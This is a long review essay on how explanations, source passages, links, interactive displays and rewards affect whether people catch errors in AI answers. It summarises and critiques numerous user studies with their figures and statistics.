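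The test should measure responses to correct and incorrect AI advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The gains came from people accepting more correct advice, so they don't show that explanations helped anyone spot an error.

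A more direct approach varies how easy an explanation is to check, as the maze researchers did. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that connect a chatbot's claim about data to the analysis behind it. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they tended to rate wrong claims as less accurate with citations than with either computer code or no explanation. Code may describe an analysis completely, but it is presumably harder for crowd workers to check, so this result fits the theory. However, the researchers measured how accurate people thought the claims were, which may differ from how often they would have acted on them.

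### Can an explanation help without verifying anything?

Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman dispute this theory in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They begin by proving that an explanation which software computes from a case and the AI's prediction can't give new information to an ideal reasoner. This reasoner knows everything about the case that the AI knows, and can draw every conclusion that follows from it. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman calls such an explanation a "garbling" of the information in the case, meaning that it can at best preserve that information.

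These explanations can therefore only help people who haven't extracted everything from the case themselves, which in practice means everyone. For example, an ideal reasoner would see the way out of a maze immediately, but showing a person the path saves them a lot of work. So the proof is compatible with Fok and Weld's view. The proof doesn't apply to evidence from outside the case, such as a Wikipedia passage the reader has never seen.

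The disagreement is about how explanations help people who aren't ideal reasoners. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations might help if they happen to correlate with the AI's mistakes. They also suggest that telling people an AI is unreliable might help more than a detailed explanation, if it leads them to use knowledge the AI lacks.

They propose estimating how much an explanation could add to people's own judgement before testing it on them. When they applied this method to the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues, most of the explanations added almost nothing, so it would have predicted the disappointing results. The exception was highlights for the AI's chosen answer on book reviews, the same condition in which Bansal and colleagues had found that people were more accurate when the AI was wrong. These results are consistent with Fok and Weld's view that explanations had little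 to offer on these tasks, but the method relies on data about the cases and people's decisions instead of a judgement about what counts as verifiable.

Guo and colleagues also re-analysed a study of fake hotel reviews in which explanations did improve accuracy, although Fok and Weld class them as unverifiable. Highlights improved accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples by 8. Highlighting random words also improved it by 7 points, even though random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from people agreeing more often with an AI that was much better at the task than they were, so the study is not strong evidence that explanations can help without verification.

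## Do explanations from language models make checking cheaper?

Language models usually give easy-to-read reasons with their answers, but those reasons don't necessarily make the answers easy to check. An explanation that lowers verification cost should let people catch the same errors in less time, or more errors in the same time. Measuring only time or only errors caught can mislead. People may finish sooner because checking has become easier, or because they have stopped checking. Easier checking can also make people take longer. Those who used to accept every answer, like the worker in the earlier example, may start checking and so spend more effort on it overall.

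A check can also fail at several points. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to check it, finding the error and acting on it. In the experiments it reviews, researchers nearly always measured whether people relied on wrong answers, but seldom whether people doubted or checked them. So when an explanation fails to reduce overreliance, it is often unclear whether people never looked for the error or looked and missed it.

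### The whole article, a few passages or a rationale

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured both time and errors. An AI had filled in a table of facts about three news articles on conservation, such as where a study took place, what technology it used and what it found. Each of 162 online participants judged 15 of these answers, and on average 30% were wrong. The researchers produced the wrong answers by asking the same language model for plausible but incorrect ones. For example, the wrong answer for a study that used motion-activated cameras was drones with thermal imaging.

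One group of 54 could open the full article. Another saw only three paragraphs from it, which a search program had picked for the words they shared with the AI's answer. The rest saw only a rationale from a language model.

| What people saw | Time per correct judgement | Judged correctly | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 26% | 9% |
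| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 19% | 16% |
| Rationale | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the share of answers people judged correctly and the share they accepted. With rationales, these shares were 80.8% and 86.5%. Accepting a right answer adds equally to both figures, so the gap between them comes entirely from the wrong answers. If *h* is the detection rate, then 0.3*h* − 0.3(1 − *h*) = −0.057, which gives *h* = 40.5%.

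People given passages took about 28% less time than people given the full article and caught at least as many wrong answers. People given rationales were even faster, but they missed most of the wrong answers, more than people given the full article did.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, because people with rationales almost never rejected a right answer. Which aid works better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people kept the same detection and false-alarm rates with an AI that was wrong half the time, they would judge 82% of its answers correctly with passages and 69% with rationales. With an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would score 84% with passages and 95% with rationales, but accepting every answer would also score 95%. In practice, people would probably be less suspicious of the more accurate AI, and a missed error may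 do more harm than a false alarm.

The rationale group had some excuse for missing errors. The researchers told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. But the researchers had asked the model to justify whatever answer it received. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. Because participants believed they were reading a second opinion and had no article to compare it with, much of their reliance was reasonable by strategy-graded standards.

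The rationales also raised people's trust in the AI that had filled in the table. People who read them rated their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the article and 4.3 for people with passages. The people who read rationales were about as confident in their own judgements as everyone else, although they missed more than twice as many errors as people who had the article.

In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues split the answers into simple ones, such as a location, and ones that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to a species. For simple answers, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For answers that drew on several parts, people with the full article did better than people with rationales and somewhat better, though not significantly, than people with passages. One possible explanation is that three paragraphs can be enough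 to show where a study took place but may leave out one of the threats.

The researchers excluded articles on which participants had barely opened the material they were given. The experiment therefore shows how well people check with each aid once they use it, but not how many would choose to use it.

### Links that few people open

In many products, the reader has to click a link to reach the evidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations separately and together. Each of 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. A fictional AI called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on half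 of them. Its explanations came from ChatGPT and its links from the search engine Perplexity.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time spent when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 s |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 s |
| Three links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 s |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 s |

People with no support accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people guessed wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both, while links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, people with links spent half a minute longer than people with no support, as one would expect if the links led some of them to check answers they would otherwise have accepted. This extra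 time would look like a disadvantage if only speed were measured.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and participants opened one on only about a quarter of the questions that had them. When they did, they rejected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they didn't, and took about two minutes instead of one. Participants chose when to click, so the links may not have caused all of this difference. Even after opening a link, they accepted 63% of wrong answers, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. People who open a link still have to find the relevant line, a step that the passages in the conservation study had largely removed.

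Adding an explanation to the links undid most of their benefit. People accepted 76.9% of wrong answers when they had both links and an explanation, nearly as many as when they had neither. They also opened links slightly less often when they had an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

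Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two thirds. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. So contradictions helped, but most people still accepted an answer that they could have refuted with one division. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

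### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much easier to reach. They asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers. Each participant saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's percentage certainty and two documents it had used. The documents opened in the same window with one click. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a comparison group saw a sentence that just repeated the verdict and certainty. The AI was wrong about half the claims. Participants could either use its verdict or call for more research.

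Explanations did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts. People used 39.5% of them with explanations of the verdict, 32.1% with explanations of the uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. They used between 71% and 76% of the right verdicts, again with no significant difference. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

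But people who saw explanations were less likely to open all the evidence. In the comparison group, 83% did so, compared with 57% of those who saw explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who saw explanations of the uncertainty. If their decisions were equally good, the explanations had made checking less work. The explanations quoted the evidence and stated which document each point came from, so a reader could go straight to the relevant sentence. For the claim that a windmill can never produce as much energy as people spend building it, the explanation cited the original wording of a misquoted passage, which gave three years or less as the time a windmill on a good site needs to produce that much energy.

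These results look much better than those of Kim and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways. Fact-checkers could reject a verdict without endorsing the opposite one, which makes doubt easier. Their task was also about checking, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a quick question usually has a different goal. In early trials, Warren and colleagues found that people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so they changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI.

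People who trusted the AI more also tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less. The correlations were modest (0.26 and −0.29) and don't show whether trust led people to skip the evidence or the evidence made them trust the AI less.

### Rationales with no source to check

Sometimes the reader has no document to consult, only the model's reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) created this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam to people who had finished secondary school and could follow the subject but probably not solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Half the answers were wrong.

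When people saw only the solution, they accepted about 53% of wrong answers and 61% of right ones. With a rationale that argued for the answer, they accepted about 58% and 75%. The model's full reasoning had a similar effect (55% and 76%). With arguments both for and against the answer, people accepted about 47% of wrong answers and 68% of right ones. This was the only form of explanation that both reduced acceptance of wrong answers and increased acceptance of right ones by more than a point or two. But each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so chance could easily account for a six-point gap. Overall accuracy was 60.4% both with the full reasoning and with arguments on both sides.

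Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a case where rationales worked well. They gave 80 people ten LSAT logic questions each, along with ChatGPT's answers, 40% of which were wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer chose the right option 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw its rationale. When the AI was right, people who saw the rationale accepted its answer more often too (89.2% against 62.5%). Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI.

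This is surprising, because Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from rationales on LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues also tried the rationales from that experiment on another group, who corrected 36.2% of errors. The content of a rationale therefore seems to matter. Bansal and colleagues had written their arguments for wrong options to sound as competent as those for right ones, whereas a model's rationale for its own mistake may contain a visible gap in logic. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step against the text.

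The result needs replication. Each group had only 20 people, and no group worked without AI. The paper also gives the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

In the same project, rationales did not help with visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. People who read rationales corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while people who saw the probability the AI gave each option corrected 37.5%. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. A written explanation of a visual pattern has the same drawback as the written directions in the maze experiments, because the reader has to match every phrase to a place in the picture.

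Another experiment with the puzzles shows that a rationale can make people more confident in an answer. Twenty-seven people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, which was either a rationale or a heat map. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

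### Making the steps easier to follow

The same reasoning may take less effort to check in a better layout. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, compared four ways of showing the steps of a solution to a school maths problem. The ordinary version was plain text. The other three were interactive and showed the steps as text, as something like computer code, or as a graph in which arrows connected each quantity to the ones that followed from it. All three let the reader move through the steps one at a time, listed the important quantities next to the problem, and kept each quantity in the same colour throughout.

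The analysis covered 125 students at two American universities. Each student saw ten solutions in one format and judged whether each solution was correct. If they thought it was wrong, they also had to name the step where it went wrong. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, one for each of the nine types in an existing collection. These types included miscalculations, missing steps, invented facts and faulty unit conversions.

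Students judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with plain text, 80.6% with interactive text, 82.5% with code and 85.6% with the graph. But nine solutions in ten were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. The graph might have raised scores merely by making students more suspicious. Each student saw only one correct solution, which is too few to measure false alarms well.

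Asking students to find the faulty step gives better evidence, because suspicion alone wouldn't tell them which step to pick. They found it 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% of the time with the graph. Suppose a solution treats a six-inch tile as 0.6 feet wide. A paragraph would mix that figure in with several others, but a graph puts it in its own box, with an arrow from the tile's width in inches, so the reader can check the conversion on its own.

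Students took 57.9 seconds per solution with the graph and 64.7 seconds with plain text, but no difference in time between any two formats was significant. So the displays seem to have helped students find more errors in about the same time. The paper reports the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of the three, but it also gives separate comparisons between formats.

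Every participant saw some form of explanation, so the study can't show whether a graph is better than the answer alone. Undergraduates could probably solve these problems themselves in about the time they spent checking. The benefit might be larger on a problem that takes an hour to solve, or it might disappear if the graph needed a hundred boxes. The interactive displays also changed the layout, colours and pace together, so it is unclear which of these helped.

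### Scoring a justification

Testing every explanation on people is slow. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes a score for how well a model's justifications help a rater tell right answers from wrong ones. The rater can be a person or another AI. The calculation has five steps:

1. A rater sees each question and answer without the justification, and judges whether the answer is right.
2. A rater sees the same question and answer with the justification, and judges again.
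3. The answers go into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether the first judgement was correct.
4. For each cell, one works out the share of answers that the rater judged correctly with the justification.
5. The score is the plain average of the four shares.

Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Without justifications, a rater accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones, so 78 judgements are correct. The justifications then change the results as follows:

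| Cell | Answers | Judged correctly with justification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted at first | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| Right answer, rejected at first | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Wrong answer, rejected at first | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Wrong answer, accepted at first | 12 | 3 | 25% |

The rater now makes 86 correct judgements instead of 78, but catches only 7 of the 20 errors, one fewer than before. The score is (100 + 90 + 50 + 25)/4, or about 66%. All four cells count equally, so the right answers don't outweigh the wrong ones just because there are more of them. A rater who accepted everything would make 80 correct judgements but score only 50%.

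A high score doesn't prove that the justifications helped. A rater who ignores them and makes random errors might have an 85% chance of being correct on each judgement, whatever they decided the first time. Every cell would then be about 85%, and so would the score. To measure what the justifications added, we also need to know how well the same rater does without them.

The researchers made that comparison with 19 students and 40 competition maths problems. The students judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each figure comes from 152 judgements, so the difference is only four correct judgements. The experiment provides no evidence that justifications helped, but it is too small to show that they did harm.

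Almost all the other scores come from AI raters. The researchers chose settings in which these raters agreed fairly well with the students, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In those settings, the AI raters could reason before judging an answer shown without a justification but had to judge immediately when they saw one, so the justification is not the only difference between the two judgements.

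Across seven language models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores. The difference came mainly from wrong answers, which raters found harder to catch when a stronger model had written the justification. Scores fell similarly over the course of one model's training. With justifications from before the model was trained on which responses people prefer, raters caught 71.7% of the wrong school maths answers that raters had accepted without a justification. With justifications from after that training, they caught 60.2%. The researchers suspect that the training made justifications for wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing. Part of the reason may also be that a better model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors are harder to spot whatever the justification.

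The researchers then rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Numbering the steps, simplifying the language or making it more formal gave no consistent improvement, and on school maths all three lowered the score. Making uncertain answers sound less confident didn't help much either, because the models often failed to detect their own errors.

Information from outside the original justification did help. For maths, a model compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. This method did not reliably help with factual questions, but having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. As with the blue line in the maze experiments, software that can find the errors may not need to leave them for the reader to catch.

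The failure of rewording and the success of the interactive displays can both be true, because an AI rater doesn't get tired or lose its place in a long paragraph, so a clearer layout helps it little. The score measures how much a justification reveals about whether the answer is right. It reflects very little of the effort a person needs to find that out, which is the part of verification cost that a better layout can reduce.

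### Checking by running the code

Programmers can check AI-generated code by running it, so they don't have to trust the AI's description of what it does. In an early study of how to make this easier, *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an editor that showed the value of each variable next to the code and updated it after every change. Without such a display, programmers have to add commands that print the values, run the program and match the output to the right lines.

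Seventeen people used the editor, eight with the live values and nine without. In one task, they chose among five AI suggestions for finding the most common pair of letters in a string, with ties going to the pair first in the alphabet. None of the suggestions was fully correct. In the other task, they had to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct.

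Six attempts at checking failed, all in the group without live values. Three people accepted code that handled ties wrongly on the letter task, and three ran out of time on the dog task before working out which suggestions were right. The difference between the groups was not significant (*p* = .206 on each task), as expected with so few people. On the dog task, people with live values spent a smaller share of their time reading suggestions (14% against 30%) and reported less mental effort, but they didn't finish significantly sooner.

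One of the three who accepted faulty code had relied partly on its comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect what a program does. A comment said the code settled ties alphabetically, but it didn't. The comment worked like a rationale, while the live values would have shown two pairs of letters with the same count.

A correct output proves less than a valid path through a maze, because it shows only that the program worked on one input. Faulty code can give the right result if the test string contains no tie. The person also has to know the right result, and often they needed the program because they didn't. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted programming, notes that people can't run partial snippets, so they have to read them, and that people are tempted to skim AI-generated code.

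The AI model in the editor is long out of date, and some newer tools run and revise their own code before a person sees it. People still have to decide whether the result is what they wanted. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 researchers' descriptions of a recent task they had done with an AI tool. 52.8% of the researchers mentioned running the code. Only about 3% mentioned automated tests, which run a program on many inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

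The researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the checks they described, and was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could have managed without it. They were describing their checks from memory, and some may have done checks they didn't mention. But running a program once and seeing a plausible chart is easy and reassuring, and it can leave an error in the underlying calculation undetected.

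### Which forms lower the cost?

The evidence is strongest for showing passages from the source, which saved people time without making them miss more errors, at least for simple facts. Explanations that quote evidence in the same window probably help too, since people read less and decided about equally well. Links make checking possible but leave most of it to the reader, and most people don't do it. Live program values and interactive graphs look promising, but the evidence for live values comes from 17 people, and the evidence for graphs comes from school maths with planted errors.

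A rationale by itself usually makes readers feel safer accepting an answer without making errors easier to find. The LSAT result is an exception, and it suggests that a rationale can help when readers have everything they need to test each step and the model's mistakes show in its reasoning. Fluent wording makes a rationale quicker to read whether or not it helps readers find errors, so reading time isn't a good measure of that help.

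People's opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to whether it helps them catch errors. In the study by Irons and colleagues, participants rated the usefulness of the material they had used to check the AI's answers. The group that used the rationales gave the highest average rating, 4.5 out of 5, but missed the most errors.

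## Do rewards for accuracy make people check?

An explanation that is easy to check helps only if people check it. If people choose to accept advice unchecked to save effort, they should do so less often when a right answer is worth more to them. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, which gives this idea some support. In three sets of experiments from 2026, people also relied less on an AI when they had money at stake, but it is less clear that they checked its answers.

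### A bonus for not accepting

Holstein and colleagues propose paying people a bonus, θ, for each problem they solve correctly alone. If θ = λ/P_H, the bonus covers the effort on average, and the person should accept an answer only when the AI is at least as accurate as they are. The worker in the earlier example is right 90% of the time and would pay 4 pence to avoid the effort, so the bonus would be 4/0.9, or about 4.4 pence.

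In the experiment, 180 online participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. The AI was right on 15 of the 30 images, including ten that people found hard to agree on. It was wrong on another ten that people usually got right. On the remaining ten, neither people nor the AI had an advantage. Participants saw each image with the AI's answer and its confidence, but no explanation. They could accept the answer or classify the image themselves on a second screen that didn't show the AI's answer. They had five minutes for all 30 images.

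One group earned 6 pence for every right answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they had classified the image themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, plus a targeted bonus of 6 pence for classifying an image themselves when the AI's confidence was below 50%. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80.

| | Plain reward | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
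|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| The same, where the AI was right and people struggled | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| The same, where the AI was wrong and people did well | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Chose to classify the image but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Final accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

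Participants clearly noticed the bonus. In the targeted group, they accepted 10.1% of the AI's answers when a bonus was available and 45.2% when it wasn't. Some of that gap would probably have appeared without the bonus, because it was available only when the AI was unsure.

But most of the fall in acceptance was not a fall in overreliance. On the ten images that the AI got wrong and people did well on, acceptance started at only 22.1%, and the bonuses cut it by 7 to 9 points. The fixed bonus cut acceptance by 44 points on the images where people needed the AI most.

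The payment rule also gave people a reason to avoid the "accept" button without thinking any harder. In the fixed-bonus group, accepting a right answer earned 3 pence, while moving to the next screen and entering the same answer earned 6. Much of the 45.4% was probably copying, though not all of it, because someone who works out an answer may reach the same one as the AI. On the images that people found hard, the fixed-bonus group accepted far fewer answers than the plain-reward group and still scored slightly higher (84.1% against 81.4%), which would be odd if they had been working alone. They also got through the most images, averaging no more than about 11 seconds each, although Holstein and colleagues had expected solving one to take 20.

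People who copy the AI's answer may still have roughly checked it against their own first impression. One participant described taking the bonus "if I was pretty sure and the AI backed it up", but the experiment can't show how many people did this.

The differences in final accuracy are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, an ordinary test would give a *t* of about 0.5, far from significant, but the paper reports *t* values of −6.0 and 5.0. Holstein and colleagues weighted each person's score by its precision, calculated as the number of images completed divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is that person's accuracy. Someone who completed 25 images with 64% accuracy would get a weight of about 109. Values of *t* that large would require roughly 7,000 people per group, so the test seems to have counted each participant more than a hundred times. Even the largest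 gain, from 49.9% to 57.3% accuracy on images that the AI got wrong, with the targeted bonus, would not be significant in an ordinary test.

The evidence for the fall in acceptance is much stronger. The reported effect sizes correspond to ordinary *t* values of about 8.7 for the fixed bonus and 7.3 for the targeted one. The weighting may still have exaggerated the fall, because it gave more weight to people who accepted nearly everything or nearly nothing. In a simple average over the three sets of ten images, acceptance fell from 48% to 21% with the fixed bonus and to 33% with the targeted one.

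### Paying for the check itself

A bonus for solving alone can discourage checking. Suppose the worker cannot get the 4.4-pence bonus by copying the AI's answer. The bonus then raises the value of solving from 5 pence to 9. A worker who checks the AI's answer, finds it right and accepts it gets no bonus, so checking is the best choice only if it costs less than 0.8 pence, down from a limit of 1 penny without the bonus. If the employer instead paid the same bonus for correcting an AI error, the limit would rise to 1.8 pence, but the employer would need a way to find out later which answers had been wrong. These sums extend the earlier formula and don't appear in the paper.

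*Closing the Motivation Gap* (Qian, Shen et al., 2026) compared rewards for checking with rewards for being right, though it used news pictures instead of AI advice. Most of the 1,421 participants first learned to do a reverse image search, which shows where a picture came from. They then judged four posts, two of which had a caption that misrepresented the picture. Some people earned a reward for doing a search and others for judging a post correctly. The reward was either money or a badge on their profile.

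Paying people to search was the only reward that immediately improved their ability to tell accurate posts from misleading ones, by 0.30 on a scale from −4 to 4. A week later, when no rewards were offered, this improvement had disappeared, and people who had earned rewards for correct judgements scored about 0.25 higher than those who had earned none.

Qian and colleagues conclude that rewards for correct answers build more lasting skill, but a simpler explanation is that people may have remembered the answers. Four of the six posts in the second session were repeated from the first, and an instant reward for a correct judgement also tells people what the answer is. Paying people to search had one lasting effect, which was that they still said they were more likely to use the search in future. Rewards for correct judgements had no clear effect on this.

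### Film questions that the AI got wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used a more direct reward for accuracy. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their AI, the language model Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

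With no money at stake, people without the AI declined 36% of questions in the first experiment, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments added stakes for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Two of these experiments reminded people of the stakes at every question, and one of those two also displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of waiting for people to ask. Each cell in the table gives the result without stakes and then with them.

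| Experiment | Requests for advice, out of 6 | Right answers, with AI | Declined, with AI | Declined, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% | 17% → 21% |
| Advice on request, with reminders | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% | 32% → 41% |
| Automatic advice, with reminders | – | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% | 35% → 39% |

People with money at stake asked for advice a little less often and gave more right answers. In the two experiments with reminders, stakes improved accuracy only for people who had the AI, so the gain probably came from relying on it less rather than from trying harder in general. When the advice appeared automatically, everyone saw it, so some people must have overruled it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked the answers up, so these people may have checked or simply trusted their memory.

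Most people who had the AI still gave its wrong answers or other wrong ones. In the first experiment with stakes, they were right on 17% of questions, declined 2%, and were wrong on about 81%. Under the payment rule, this works out to an average loss of 6.4 cents per question. People without the AI lost about 1.3 cents per question, and anyone could have avoided losing money by declining every question.

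Their confidence helps explain this. When money was at stake, people with the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for people without it. Someone with a 73.5% chance of being right can expect to gain 4.7 cents by answering. Answering therefore made sense given what people with the AI believed, and higher stakes would have made it look even more attractive.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI here cannot have been sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. They are right by the outcome-graded standard. But much of the reliance is easier to defend by the strategy-graded standard, because participants had no way of knowing how often the AI was wrong and may have had good experiences with better chatbots. Three newer models that the researchers tried often answered the film questions correctly, except for the hardest question.

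### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes AI as a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. It calls adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguishes this from deliberately handing over one part of a task, as people do with a calculator.

Their experiments used a modified Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The obvious but wrong answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. Checking it takes one addition, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents.

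In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it up to give the right answer to some questions and the obvious but wrong answer to others. People who had the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it wasn't.

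The cost-benefit account doesn't easily explain this, because these wrong answers take little effort to check. People may have had too little reason to check, since they earned nothing extra for a right answer. Or the answers may have seemed so obvious that people never considered whether checking was worth the effort.

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants a limit of 30 seconds per question. People with the limit did not rely on the AI more. They consulted it on 49.9% of questions, compared with 53.9% without the limit, and followed about the same share of its wrong answers (72.3% against 74.6%). A time limit makes solving and checking harder, but consulting a chatbot also takes time, so the limit made every option harder. It also made errors harder to fix. In an analysis that pooled all three experiments, people with the time limit replaced a wrong answer from the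 chatbot with the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without a limit.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents for each right answer, along with an entry in a $20 lottery. They also learned after every question whether they had been right. The changes in how they used the chatbot's answers are the best sign in any of these experiments that people checked:

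| When people consulted the chatbot | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected its wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected its right answers | 12.4% | 7.8% |

People went from being 1.6 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to being 5.4 times as likely. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected more right answers too. An improvement like this in telling wrong answers from right ones makes checking worth the effort. However, these rates cover only the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, so some of the change may have come from consulting it on different questions.

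The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which showed people that the chatbot made mistakes and that obvious answers were often traps. There is some reason to think that much of the effect came from the feedback. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) raised the stakes of several reasoning tasks a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. The 1,236 students in Nairobi who took part spent 40% longer on the tasks when the stakes were very high, but did only slightly better or no better, even on questions with tempting wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people got 64.2% of questions right without the chatbot if they had rewards and feedback, compared with 42.4% if they had neither. The rewards were only 20 cents and a lottery ticket, so they probably don't explain the whole difference.

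Even with both, people followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot. Shaw and Nave count each of these as surrender, although people may have checked some of them and missed the error.

### Is accepting a choice or a bias?

People can over-rely on AI without making any error in reasoning, as the earlier rule for accepting implies. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result. Its formula for the value of a check has the same form as the earlier one. In this model, perfectly rational workers who are bad at spotting errors may hand over the task and barely check the result, even though their employer would be better off if they did the work themselves.

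The model by Huang and colleagues also implies that higher stakes should make more people check. With the figures from their main example, doubling the stakes more than halves the skill at spotting errors that a moderately efficient worker needs for checking to be worthwhile. But the model shows only that rational people could behave this way. Real people may not, and there are at least three other explanations for why they accept wrong answers.

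The first is misplaced trust. People may think the AI is more accurate than it is. This fits the film experiments, where people with the AI were highly confident, and the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, where each standard deviation of extra trust in AI multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that it is rational for people to rely more on an AI they consider more accurate, but that their beliefs often lag behind its actual performance.

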